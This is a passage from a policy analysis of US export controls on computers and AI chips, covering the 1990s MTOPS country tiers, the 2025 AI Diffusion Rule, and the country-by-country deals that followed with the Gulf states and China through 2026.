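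The law was much plainer about five countries, which the President could not remove from Tier 3. China and Russia had to stay because they were nuclear-weapon states outside NATO, and India, Israel and Pakistan had to stay as long as they refused to sign the NPT.

There seems to be no public record of Israel formally protesting its placement in the same tier as Russia and China. A complaint could easily have stayed private, since the bureau kept foreign governments' comments on the 1996 rule out of its public file. The placement also did Israel fairly little harm. Israeli buyers bought 48 high-performance American computers between January 1996 and September 1997, more than buyers in any other Tier 3 country except China. Israel had faced more uncertainty earlier. MERIP's *Washington Watch* (1990) quotes Gary Milhollin, a critic of supercomputer sales to Israel, complaining that the US government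 "won't confirm that the deals are dead".

After 1997 all three of these governments knew which treaty they would have to sign for easier access to computers, and none of them signed it. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Publishing the condition could hardly have changed their minds, because a nuclear arsenal mattered far more to them than that access.

### India, Cray and PARAM

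India had faced tighter restrictions before. In the mid-1980s the US government refused to let the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore buy a supercomputer from Cray, the leading American maker, because it feared that India would use the machine to design nuclear weapons and missiles. It later allowed the sale of a less powerful Cray for weather forecasting, under safeguards. In 1988 the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing to build a supercomputer at home. The centre unveiled its first, the PARAM 8000, in 1991. It linked many ordinary processors instead of relying on a few very fast ones, as a Cray did.

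Indian accounts usually present PARAM as a direct response to the refusal. The dates and the centre's mission support that, and the refusal very likely made the project more urgent and easier to fund. But India might have built a similar machine anyway. An aeronautical laboratory in Bangalore had produced a computer with linked processors in 1986, and research groups in several countries were trying the same approach.

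PARAM also left India dependent on American technology. GAO reported in 1998 that the machines ran on American microprocessors. US Energy Department officials believed they reached about 2,000 MTOPS, though India did not let them test one. The department thought India could make better use of computers in that range in its weapons programme after the 1998 tests. India also imported 19 high-performance American computers without individual licences between January 1996 and September 1997. The refusal may have delayed India, but India could still get computers powerful enough to be useful.

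PARAM is poor evidence about hidden criteria, because India knew why Washington objected. India had refused to join the NPT, which also kept it out of most nuclear trade. It built PARAM in response to export restrictions, and a fuller explanation from Washington would probably not have stopped it.

### Why the tiers came apart

Limits set in MTOPS quickly became outdated. Reinsch told the Senate in 1997 that the government had treated a 195-MTOPS computer as a supercomputer in 1992, and that shops were now selling faster ones for less than $2,000. The Arms Control Association's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations* noted that by January 2001 Intel was rating its Pentium III chips at up to about 2,630 MTOPS. A single home-computer chip could therefore exceed the limit that had applied to Russian weapons laboratories five years earlier.

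Buyers could also link many weaker, uncontrolled computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because it controlled individual machines and could not stop countries from doing this. It also called MTOPS an outdated and invalid measure. These flaws were in the technical threshold, and faster chips made them worse. Correcting every country's placement would not have fixed them.

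In January 2001 the Clinton administration merged Tiers 1 and 2 and kept Tiers 3 and 4. It had concluded that there were "no meaningful or effective control measures for computer hardware", according to IT World Canada's *U.S. government throws in towel on computer export limits*. It said it would prefer to remove most hardware controls, but left that decision to the incoming Bush administration.

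When the controls became hopeless is open to dispute. GAO found in 1998 that Tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The Commerce Department thought this test was out of date because buyers could assemble that much computing power from ordinary parts. GAO had a good case on finished machines, which were its main focus, but its own finding on clusters two years later supported the department.

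Officials explained the six criteria for countries badly and may have applied them badly, but the criteria did not cause the tiers to collapse, and publishing them in 1995 would not have slowed the chip industry. Poor explanation did more damage when officials raised the limits. They justified the increases by saying that computers had become "widely available" and "uncontrollable", and GAO told Congress in February 2000 that it could not assess the July 1999 increase because neither term was clearly defined.

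Such claims needed checking because hardware forecasts could also be wrong. Officials later defended a further increase partly by predicting that servers with 32 Itanium processors would be widely available. IT World Canada reported that only one of the ten companies GAO surveyed had such a machine.

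## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the United States again sorted the world's countries into tiers for access to computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect that day, but companies had until 15 May to comply. BIS gave them the extra time partly because the 2018 Act calls for export rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely". BIS published much more about these tiers than the Clinton administration had about its own. Most of the detail concerned how many chips a buyer could have, and very little explained why a country was in a particular tier.

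### How the rule worked

Earlier chip controls had covered China and a limited set of other countries. BIS said Chinese companies were getting round them by buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. The new rule therefore required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, then relaxed that requirement for buyers the bureau trusted more.

Buyers in the United States and 18 partners could generally get chips without a licence. The partners were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden). A buyer's ultimate parent company also had to be headquartered in one of these places, so a Polish company couldn't avoid the limits by ordering through a subsidiary in Berlin. Buyers had to certify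 that they would not pass the chips to companies outside these places, or rent those companies enough computing power to train a leading model.

For Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in group D:5, BIS kept its presumption of denial.

Every other country faced a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for a country reached that total, and would then refuse further applications. An Nvidia H100, then the standard AI chip, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap allowed each country roughly 50,000 of them. BIS promised to publish running totals online.

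Sources disagree about how many countries the rule capped. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, put the number at about 120, while Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) put it at about 150. Of the world's roughly 195 countries, 19 were in the top group and about two dozen in the bottom, so the higher figure is probably more accurate.

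The rule offered several ways for a capped country to receive more than 50,000 chips. Two of them depended on validated end users, companies that BIS vets in advance and then allows to receive chips without a licence for each shipment. The table gives the limits in chips equivalent to the H100.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | Buyers in a capped country | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027 |
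| Government assurances | A capped country whose government reached an agreement with Washington | Up to about 100,000 chips per country |
| Small-order exemption | Buyers outside D:5 and Macau | About 1,700 chips per buyer per year |
| National validated end user | Approved companies from anywhere except D:5 and Macau | Per company in each country: about 320,000 chips in 2027, after lower limits of 100,000 in late 2025 and 270,000 a year later |
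| Universal validated end user | Approved companies from the top group | 25% of the company's AI computing power outside the top group, and 7% in any one country there |

American companies with universal status also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Small orders and chips for national validated end users did not count towards a country's cap.

BIS explained how it chose the limits for national validated end users. It estimated how large a chip cluster a developer would need to train the most advanced models, and set the limits about 12 months behind that. An outside engineer could check this estimate and dispute it.

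The caps were less generous than they looked because BIS set them in computing power, and each newer chip uses up more of the allowance. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calculated that 50,000 H100s were equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or about 13,000 of its GB300s. The computer tiers of the 1990s had the same weakness, although BIS planned to review the 2025 caps every year.

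The small-order exemption had a published threshold, which might have led dealers to split their orders. In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Polish Institute of International Affairs asked whether buyers could set up fictitious companies to place many small orders. The rule partly prevented this by making subsidiaries of the same parent share one allowance. Otherwise it relied on buyers' own certificates, so front companies with no visible common owner might each have claimed 1,700 chips, but BIS dropped the rule before this could be tested.

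### The stated grounds and the actual placements

BIS gave two reasons for choosing the countries in the top group. Their governments had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies, and each country had an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in ways that served the security and foreign policy goals the United States shared with its allies. Publishing these reasons was an improvement on the Clinton administration, which had not published its criteria at the start.

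But the second ground changed within the document. The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work. When BIS explained that restriction six pages later, it listed the same countries and again described an ecosystem that would encourage firms to use advanced AI, this time for activities with "significant economic benefits". A country could do well on one version and badly on the other. Israel and Poland were both in the capped group. Israel, with its large technology industry, would presumably do well on the economic version, while Poland, a NATO member bordering Ukraine, would have a strong case on the security version.

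The European Union is a good test of the grounds for the tiers because its members share a regulation on exports of dual-use goods. The rule placed ten members in the top tier and 17 below it. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the 17: all 13 countries that had joined since 2004, plus Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal.

Stronger enforcement could explain why the rule treated Spain and Portugal differently, since national authorities issue licences and catch smugglers. Spain's enforcement may well be better than Portugal's, but BIS did not say how good enforcement had to be and published no finding about either country.

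The placements are harder to explain by alignment. The top group included Ireland, which is militarily neutral, but not Poland, Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania, which CSIS said had vigorously supported US security initiatives, especially since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. PISM called the basis for the top group unclear and the omission of many EU members, Israel and Switzerland questionable.

None of this proves that BIS put any country in the wrong tier. A country had to satisfy both grounds, so officials could always defend excluding a loyal ally by citing its poor export controls, or a country with excellent controls by citing its interests. An outsider could not refute that defense without seeing the evidence on both grounds.

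The split was also hard to enforce. Davies pointed out in the Euronews article *What impact will the US' new AI chip export restrictions have* that there are no regular customs checks on goods going from Germany to Austria. The German buyer would have promised not to send chips to an Austrian company without permission, but no routine border check would have enforced that promise. If Austria was a diversion risk, Germany's unlimited supply left much of that risk in place. The promise might still have restrained large companies, which keep records and have a lot to lose.

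### What observers guessed

Outside experts tried to work out the reasons. CSIS suspected that Washington applied an unofficial second filter, seeking partners whose re-export controls and enforcement closely matched its own. It guessed that India was capped because of its legacy of non-alignment, Switzerland because of its neutrality, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates because they were outside Western intelligence-sharing arrangements. It thought Washington had flagged countries in South-East Asia and eastern Europe as diversion risks. The rule itself contains no such finding about any named country in the capped group.

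Antonia Hmaidi, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, told Davies that the choice of European countries was "baffling". She suggested that some might have been left out because they were less advanced in AI, which she thought would be a short-sighted reason. She said Portugal wasn't about to buy big data centres, but might be in five years.

The guess about enforcement is the most plausible because it is close to what BIS said. Neutrality can't be a general rule if Ireland was in the top group, and a lack of AI development doesn't explain Israel's exclusion. Each guess might still be right for some countries, since officials could have had different reasons for different countries.

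Portugal would have had trouble acting on these guesses, because it needed more AI companies and data centres if Hmaidi was right but better export inspectors if CSIS was right. In the latter case, rushing to build data centres might even have made Washington more worried about diversion.

### How the excluded governments responded

Poland's embassy in Washington asked the US administration within days to explain the measures, deputy digital affairs minister Dariusz Standerski told Polish radio (Notes from Poland, 2025). He said that Poland was using less than 10% of its new limit, and that the cap would not stop the development of Polish AI that year or the next but would be a problem in the long term. Poland therefore had little to lose at first, and little reason to spend money on stricter enforcement.

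Switzerland also asked for reasons and a better category. *Fewer AI chips for Switzerland*, an article in the online retailer Digitec's magazine, reported on a newspaper interview with the economics minister, Guy Parmelin. "We first need to understand the reasons for this," he said, and he wondered whether the US had security concerns or wanted to slow Swiss development. He said the Swiss government was in contact with Washington to clarify the country's category and, if possible, avert the restrictions before they took effect. When the newspaper asked whether the US had first listed Switzerland as trustworthy and then changed its mind, he was evasive. Swissinfo reported the interview in late January, along with the dismay of the country's federal technology institutes.

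After Trump took office, Switzerland hired Akin Gump, one of Washington's largest lobbying firms, to work on its access to chips. According to Swissinfo, the contract became public because American law requires lobbyists to report such work. The public therefore learned more about Switzerland's effort to change its tier than about why it had been placed there.

On the day the rule was announced, the European Commission's technology and trade chiefs responded in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. They wrote that it was in America's own interest to let the whole EU buy advanced chips without limits, and called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They challenged the EU's treatment under the rule but did not ask how Washington had decided on it.

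Members of the European Parliament made the single-market argument most explicitly, in a question to the Commission for a debate on 11 February. According to the European Parliament, they said that the rule divided member states into tiers and endangered the EU's common approach to AI. Publishing the criteria would not have answered this objection, because Greece and France would still have been in different tiers of one market even if BIS had proved that Greek export controls were weak. PISM made a similar argument on 17 January, when it advised the excluded EU states to work together for a place in the top group.

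Analysts described the stakes for India, Israel and Portugal more clearly than ministers did. CSIS expected India to be the second-hardest hit country, after Malaysia. India had about 3 gigawatts of data centres planned, and Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance Industries, had announced a campus in Gujarat that would cost $20–30 billion. CSIS predicted that India and the Gulf states would accept the rule in public but resent it in private. Brookings predicted that countries including Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates would work on supply chains beyond the reach of US controls. These were American forecasts, and the Indian and Israeli governments may have seen things differently. Hmaidi's comment suggests that most of the harm to Portugal, as to Poland, lay in the future.

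Malaysia had more to lose immediately. CSIS, using industry data, put Malaysia's data-centre capacity at 100 megawatts in 2023 and expected about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, much of it for AI. The American worry about China was also easiest to understand there, because ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts. A published finding about Chinese tenants would have given the Malaysian government something to act on.

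Salathé, of the federal technology institute in Lausanne, told Swissinfo that his institution was already considering how many chips it would need over the next five years, but that this was "impossible to plan if you don't even know if your orders will be realised". He mainly needed to know whether the rule would survive and how much of the Swiss allowance other buyers would take, so better criteria for countries would have helped him only a little.

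There is one possible sign, though a weak one, that exclusion led a government to tighten its controls. On 2 April 2025 the Swiss government adopted new export controls on dual-use goods in emerging technologies to bring its rules into line with those of its main trading partners, as CSIS's guess would have led it to do. But the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council to harmonise export controls for dual-use goods* (2025) gave the blockage of multilateral export controls as the reason and did not mention the chip rule. The decision is even weaker evidence that secrecy about the reasons for Switzerland's low placement had any effect.

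The rule would have been a poor test of deterrence anyway. Governments knew from the start that a new president would decide its future, so it made sense for them to lobby before spending money on enforcement.

### The defence of the rule

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that most buyers would hardly notice the rule. It said that the overwhelming majority of orders, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations, were for fewer than 1,700 chips, and that these buyers would get their chips faster than before. It added that larger buyers could apply for validated status, and that the world's AI would meanwhile run on American technology under American security standards.

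Some capped countries stood to gain. CSIS pointed out that buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip. Now they would have the small-order exemption and a presumption of approval up to the cap. The United Arab Emirates, which had spent months negotiating over chips, would probably welcome the clarity, since a published limit of 50,000 chips can be better than a confidential case-by-case decision, even for a country that would prefer no limit.

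Companies also had fairly detailed instructions. To gain validated status, a company had to show that it met physical, cyber and personnel security standards, had no ties to certain military and intelligence bodies, and did not depend on Chinese advanced chips or networking equipment. BIS promised applicants for universal status that it would impose no conditions beyond the published guidelines. It made no such promise to applicants for national status, who might face other requirements depending on the risks of their location. Brookings complained that the criteria for approving companies were unclear. That is overstated for the security requirements, which fill pages of the rule, but fairer for national status, because a Malaysian applicant could not know what extra conditions its location would bring.

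### Was a doubled cap an exit path?

The closest thing to an exit path for a government was an increase of up to 100% in its cap. BIS could grant this if the government gave Washington suitable assurances that it would protect advanced chips, and would then add the country to a second published list, which was empty when the rule came out. The State and Commerce Departments would lead the talks, and a company that wanted more chips for a country could give BIS the names of officials there to contact.

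From this, governments could learn whom to talk to and what they might gain, but not how much they had to do. BIS described the assurances only as a commitment to protect chips in line with US national security interests. The White House said that the agreements would align a country's export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with those of the United States. Clean energy was not among the grounds for the top group, so a government studying those grounds would not have known to prepare for it. The rule set no deadline for a decision and no standard for judging whether an assurance was good enough.

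A country that reached an agreement would have stayed in the middle group. Its buyers would still have needed licences for large orders, and its companies couldn't have applied for universal status. BIS planned to review the allowances each year with the State, Defense and Energy Departments, but it described no procedure for moving a country into the top group. CSIS also described the middle tier as one where countries could improve their access but not reach the top tier.

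The offer therefore gave countries a published way to get more chips, but it fell well short of an exit path. It may also have been a weak incentive, because a successful agreement gave the whole country about 50,000 extra chips, while a single approved company could eventually have 320,000 without using any of the country's cap. A government with a strong national data-centre company might have gained more by helping it qualify.

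Officials may have kept the top tier closed so that they would never have to admit a country they still distrusted. CSIS thought this would do more harm, because countries resent a system more when they cannot move up in it. It recommended "clear graduation requirements" for middle-tier countries. If full promotion wasn't possible, it suggested that Washington create an intermediate tier with higher caps for countries that agreed to improve enforcement.

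The vagueness also left room for bargaining over other matters, because the rule didn't limit what Washington could ask for in return for a higher cap. Matthew Eitel of the Center for European Policy Analysis, another Washington think tank, told Davies that Trump could refuse to raise a country's cap unless it met NATO spending commitments and supported peacekeeping in Ukraine. Hmaidi doubted that Trump could trade national security for concessions on technology regulation.

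### Why the rule never took hold

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the new requirements and said it would formally rescind and replace the rule. The Trump administration then negotiated access with individual countries, starting in the Gulf.

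The change of administration probably decided the rule's fate. The Biden administration published the rule despite having heard the main objections. The Commission said on 13 January that it had already shared its concerns with Washington, and an Oracle executive had been attacking the plan in blog posts since 19 December. Bloomberg's *White House unveils new curbs on exporting Nvidia AI chips* reported at the time that Trump's team was left to decide whether to implement curbs that had met "fierce industry opposition".

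CSIS thought Trump would more likely than not embrace the rule and expand it, because it put pressure on China and gave Washington something to bargain with. His officials were persuaded otherwise, perhaps by companies, which had both a motive and access. Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach", and the Semiconductor Industry Association protested as well, as eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden's AI chip sales restrictions* reported. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS estimated would probably have taken it over the 7% limit there. Yet the official record of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) contained only 67 public comments by 16 May.

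The effect of allied protest is harder to judge. In its announcement, BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and stifled innovation, and would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to second-tier status. The second reason echoes the complaints from Europe. But it was also a convenient criticism of a predecessor's policy, and the administration was in tariff disputes with many of the same countries, so it was not avoiding diplomatic friction in general. Officials may have used the protests to justify a decision they wanted to make for commercial reasons.

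## Access by negotiation, May 2025 to autumn 2026

After BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it went back to enforcing a narrower set of licence requirements. Sellers needed a licence to send advanced chips to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6. Sales to Poland, Switzerland and Malaysia therefore needed no licence, unless a Chinese company owned the buyer. Sales to the Gulf states, which were in D:4, still needed one. The US published no cap, so how much Gulf buyers could purchase depended on talks between governments, an approach *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) calls "Compute Diplomacy".

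### The UAE and Saudi agreements

On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments unveiled a planned AI campus with 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, starting with 1 gigawatt. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 would build the campus and run it with several American companies. The governments reserved its computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and promised stricter "know your customer" checks on who rents the machines.

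The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) is four paragraphs long and does not specify a number of chips, a sum of money or a security standard. The figures came from the press. MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* noted that official statements did not name the chips, and cited earlier reports of up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Middle East AI News' *UAE-US to launch AI cluster with 5GW data centre in Abu Dhabi* put G42's share at a fifth. The same outlet's *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans* described a promise to match data-centre investment in the region with equal investment in the United States.

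| Term of the UAE agreement | In official statements of May 2025 | In press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the campus | 5 gigawatts, 1 of them first | The same |
| Chips | No figure | Up to 500,000 a year until 2027, perhaps extended to 2030 |
| G42's share | No figure | 20% |
| Investment in the US | Easier entry for UAE funds, no sum | Equal to data-centre investment in the region |
| Security | Promises to prevent diversion and check customers | No detailed terms |

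BIS licensed American companies first. Microsoft and Oracle got approval for projects in the UAE, and Microsoft's president said his company had to satisfy "very strict conditions", according to Hawkins in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*. On 19 November 2025, six months after the framework, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced the first approvals for the Gulf companies. G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s.

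By the conversion CSIS used for the Diffusion Rule, 35,000 GB300s equal about 135,000 H100s. Each company could therefore buy more than two and a half times the computing power that the rule would have allowed a whole capped country on ordinary licences over three years. That was still less than half of what the rule would eventually have allowed a single approved company in one country. The 35,000 chips were about a third of the 100,000 a year that G42 had reportedly been promised.

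The Commerce Department said that both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but it did not list them, and Hawkins's sources declined to describe them. Two promises were public: G42 would divest from Huawei, and Humain would not buy Huawei equipment. Another government could ask its companies to make the same promises, but it would not know whether they were enough to win approval.

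It also couldn't tell how much the UAE's money mattered. In March 2025, when the Diffusion Rule was still due to apply, the UAE had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Hawkins reported that some US officials remained worried about Gulf ties to Beijing. The investment may have outweighed those worries, or the security terms may have addressed them.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because a detailed account of how G42 guards its data centres would help a thief. But publishing a general requirement to remove Chinese network equipment would not help a thief, and a government hoping for a similar licence would want to know about the requirement.

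The chips took even longer to arrive. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says the ambassador confirmed the first delivery of advanced Nvidia chips in May 2026, a year after the framework and six months after G42's licence. In Saudi Arabia, Humain had systems with AMD's MI355X chips running by the end of August, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October, Humain added 84 megawatts of capacity to its deal with Nvidia, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Of that, 50 megawatts were for an American customer the newspaper could not name.

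### A tier for one country

In July 2026 BIS published *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* in the Federal Register, giving its reasons for improving the UAE's position. It cited the country's help against Iran, including in the recent American military operation Epic Fury, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It also praised the UAE's export controls and noted that a BIS officer was stationed there to monitor trade. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presented the change as a reward for military help.

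BIS moved the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. Buyers in other A:5 countries generally didn't need a chip licence, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted only certain buyers: the Emirati government, eight American companies and their subsidiaries, G42, and a related company called Core42. In effect the UAE had a tier to itself, though readers of the country table could learn this only from the footnote. The exemptions for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027. If the two have not become American companies by then, they must apply again to keep their status.

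Other companies in the UAE can apply for the same treatment. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and BIS must tell the applicant within five more days. The Diffusion Rule had given capped governments no deadline or named decision-maker. But officials make a "case-by-case assessment" of American interests that includes the applicant's compliance record, and they published no threshold for passing it.

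In one sentence of the July rule, BIS said it intended to favourably review chip applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. It gave no reason specific to the company. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted the Commerce Secretary to testify about the rule. There is no public proof that the payment influenced the decision, but if BIS had judged MGX against published criteria, it could have cited them to defend the decision.

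The July rule is the fullest public explanation of one country's treatment in this period, but another country would find it hard to use as a guide. Lorvia could invite a BIS officer and improve its customs service, but it couldn't help in a military operation that had already taken place, and it wouldn't know whether a better customs service alone would be enough.

### The draft based on order size

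In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that the administration was drafting a worldwide licensing system that would have replaced some of this bargaining with fixed levels. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware* described three, measured in Nvidia GB300s or their equivalent. Orders of up to about 1,000 chips would get a simplified review and might qualify for an exemption. Buyers planning larger installations would need clearance from the Commerce Department before the seller could apply for a licence, and might have to disclose their business activities and accept inspections. Once a single company had about 200,000 chips in one country, the host government would have to negotiate with Washington, give security assurances and commit to investment in American AI.

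The Diffusion Rule would have treated a German and a Polish company differently even if both ordered 5,000 chips. Under the draft, orders of that size would have put both in the middle level. Each company could have determined its level from the size of its order, and could have ordered less to get lighter treatment. Officials would also not have had to announce that they trusted Germany more than Poland.

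They might still have acted on that view. The size of an order indicates how much damage diversion could do, but very little about how likely diversion is. To judge that likelihood, officials would have had to assess the buyer and its country during clearance or in talks, where the public would not see their reasons. With a ranking, Poland at least knows that officials rated it lower.

Smugglers could have split their orders to stay under the lowest limit, as they could under the Diffusion Rule's small-order exemption. A large developer could also have spread its machines across several countries to stay under 200,000 in each. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) gives the example of Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300s. If Nscale had divided them among several European countries, it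 might have avoided the top level everywhere, but it would still have needed clearance at each large site.

The investment condition was the most contentious. Saif Khan, a former national security official under Biden, thought the draft could help keep technology from spreading to adversaries, but he feared that the administration meant to "use the controls as negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security". The condition had some security value, because money spent on American data centres helps keep the largest concentrations of computing power in the United States. But it wouldn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Warsaw. The reported draft also didn't settle how much investment would be enough, so governments would have had to guess the amount.

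Nvidia's shares fell 1.7% on the day of the report. A White House official told Axios that the draft "does not reflect what President Trump has said on export controls". On 13 March the White House budget office listed the rule as withdrawn, without further details.

Three days later the Commerce Department invited proposals under the American AI Exports Program, which Trump had ordered in July 2025. Groups of American companies could offer foreign buyers a package of hardware, data storage, models, security and applications. Some groups would keep the full package on offer, while others would form for a particular deal. Fudan University interprets this as a shift from checking every project towards relying on a few suppliers that Washington can influence. The programme chooses sellers but doesn't specify how a foreign government can qualify as a buyer.

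### Published conditions for sales to China

China, the main target of the controls, received clearer written conditions than the Gulf states did. When the Bureau of Industry and Security moved H200-class chips to case-by-case review in January 2026, it limited the new policy to chips already on sale in the United States and capped their memory bandwidth, at 6,500 gigabytes per second, as well as their TPP. The exporter also had to show or certify the following:

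- Sales to China would not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users.
- The total computing power of the model shipped to China and Macau would not exceed half of that shipped to customers in the United States.
- No military, intelligence or weapons-related user would receive the chips or remote access to them.
- The buyer had procedures for screening its own customers, and the exporter had listed any intended remote users from eight places, including China and Russia.
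- The buyer's site had physical security, which the exporter had to describe.
- An independent American laboratory would test each shipment in the United States before export.

On 14 January the White House also imposed a 25% tariff on imported chips in the same performance class, with exemptions for most American uses. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the president tied the tariff to his earlier plan to allow H200 sales in return for 25% of the revenue. The new export policy covered only exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese buyer would have to enter the United States first.

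An exporter could calculate in advance whether it met the 50% limit, and a laboratory could measure bandwidth. The security conditions were vaguer. BIS asked for "rigorous" customer checks without defining them. An exporter that met every condition still earned only a case-by-case review. Publishing the conditions let exporters prepare for them, but they were still hard to enforce. Maxwell Roberts, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, pointed out that BIS would struggle to verify who used the chips once they were in China.

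American licences came well before sales. In *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, Li (2026) reported in July that more Chinese buyers had American approval but deliveries were negligible, with both Washington and Beijing scrutinising the trade. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, after China had approved imports case by case. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

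Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Chinese officials were separately deciding which imports to allow, so secret American criteria alone don't explain the slow start.

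### A year of doubt about Chinese subsidiaries

The most damaging uncertainty of the period was whether sellers still needed a licence to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies after BIS shelved the Diffusion Rule. BIS had introduced that requirement in November 2023, but some sellers apparently concluded that it had lapsed.

On Friday 29 May 2026 an unsigned paper about the gap was circulating in Washington. It claimed that "the floodgates have quietly opened". BIS responded that Sunday with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied. Until further notice, BIS allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using chips they already had.

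Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters reported one industry source's estimate that companies had exported hundreds of thousands of the chips during the year of doubt. Even 200,000 would be nearly three times the number BIS licensed for G42 and Humain together. But the estimate is weakly supported. Asia Times attributed it to "industry estimates" but was citing the same Reuters report. Nvidia said it could not have made such shipments, because the Commerce Department had imposed the licence requirement on it in a separate letter.

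Nvidia's statement doesn't rule out the estimate, since other companies build and sell servers containing its chips. According to The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, officials feared that Chinese firms had bought such servers through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. If so, BIS had given its clearest instruction privately to the chip designer while leaving server makers to interpret the public rules. BIS had to explain in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), published on 17 June, that the guidance also covered products containing the chips.

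The law firm Hogan Lovells warned that BIS could now hold sellers strictly liable for exports to these subsidiaries, so even an honest seller could be penalised for breaking the rule unknowingly. A cautious company would have turned down Chinese-owned customers throughout the year and lost their orders to a bolder competitor.

This uncertainty did not protect any source or inspection method. BIS could have prevented it by adding a sentence to its May 2025 announcement. Asia Times reported that many Chinese firms rushed to install equipment in Singapore and Malaysia instead, so they seem to have treated the uncertainty as an opportunity.

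### What other governments did

Governments elsewhere also pledged large investments in the United States, but mostly in exchange for lower tariffs. Switzerland, which had lobbied against its place in the Diffusion Rule, agreed in November 2025 that its companies would invest $200 billion there, and the United States cut its tariff on Swiss goods from 39% to 15%. Swiss buyers didn't need a chip licence by then, so uncertainty about chip criteria is a poor explanation for the pledge. But chips were plainly part of India's bargain. Its joint trade statement with the United States in February 2026 included a promise to increase trade in graphics processors, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. The statement isn't evidence, however, that India was guessing at hidden criteria.

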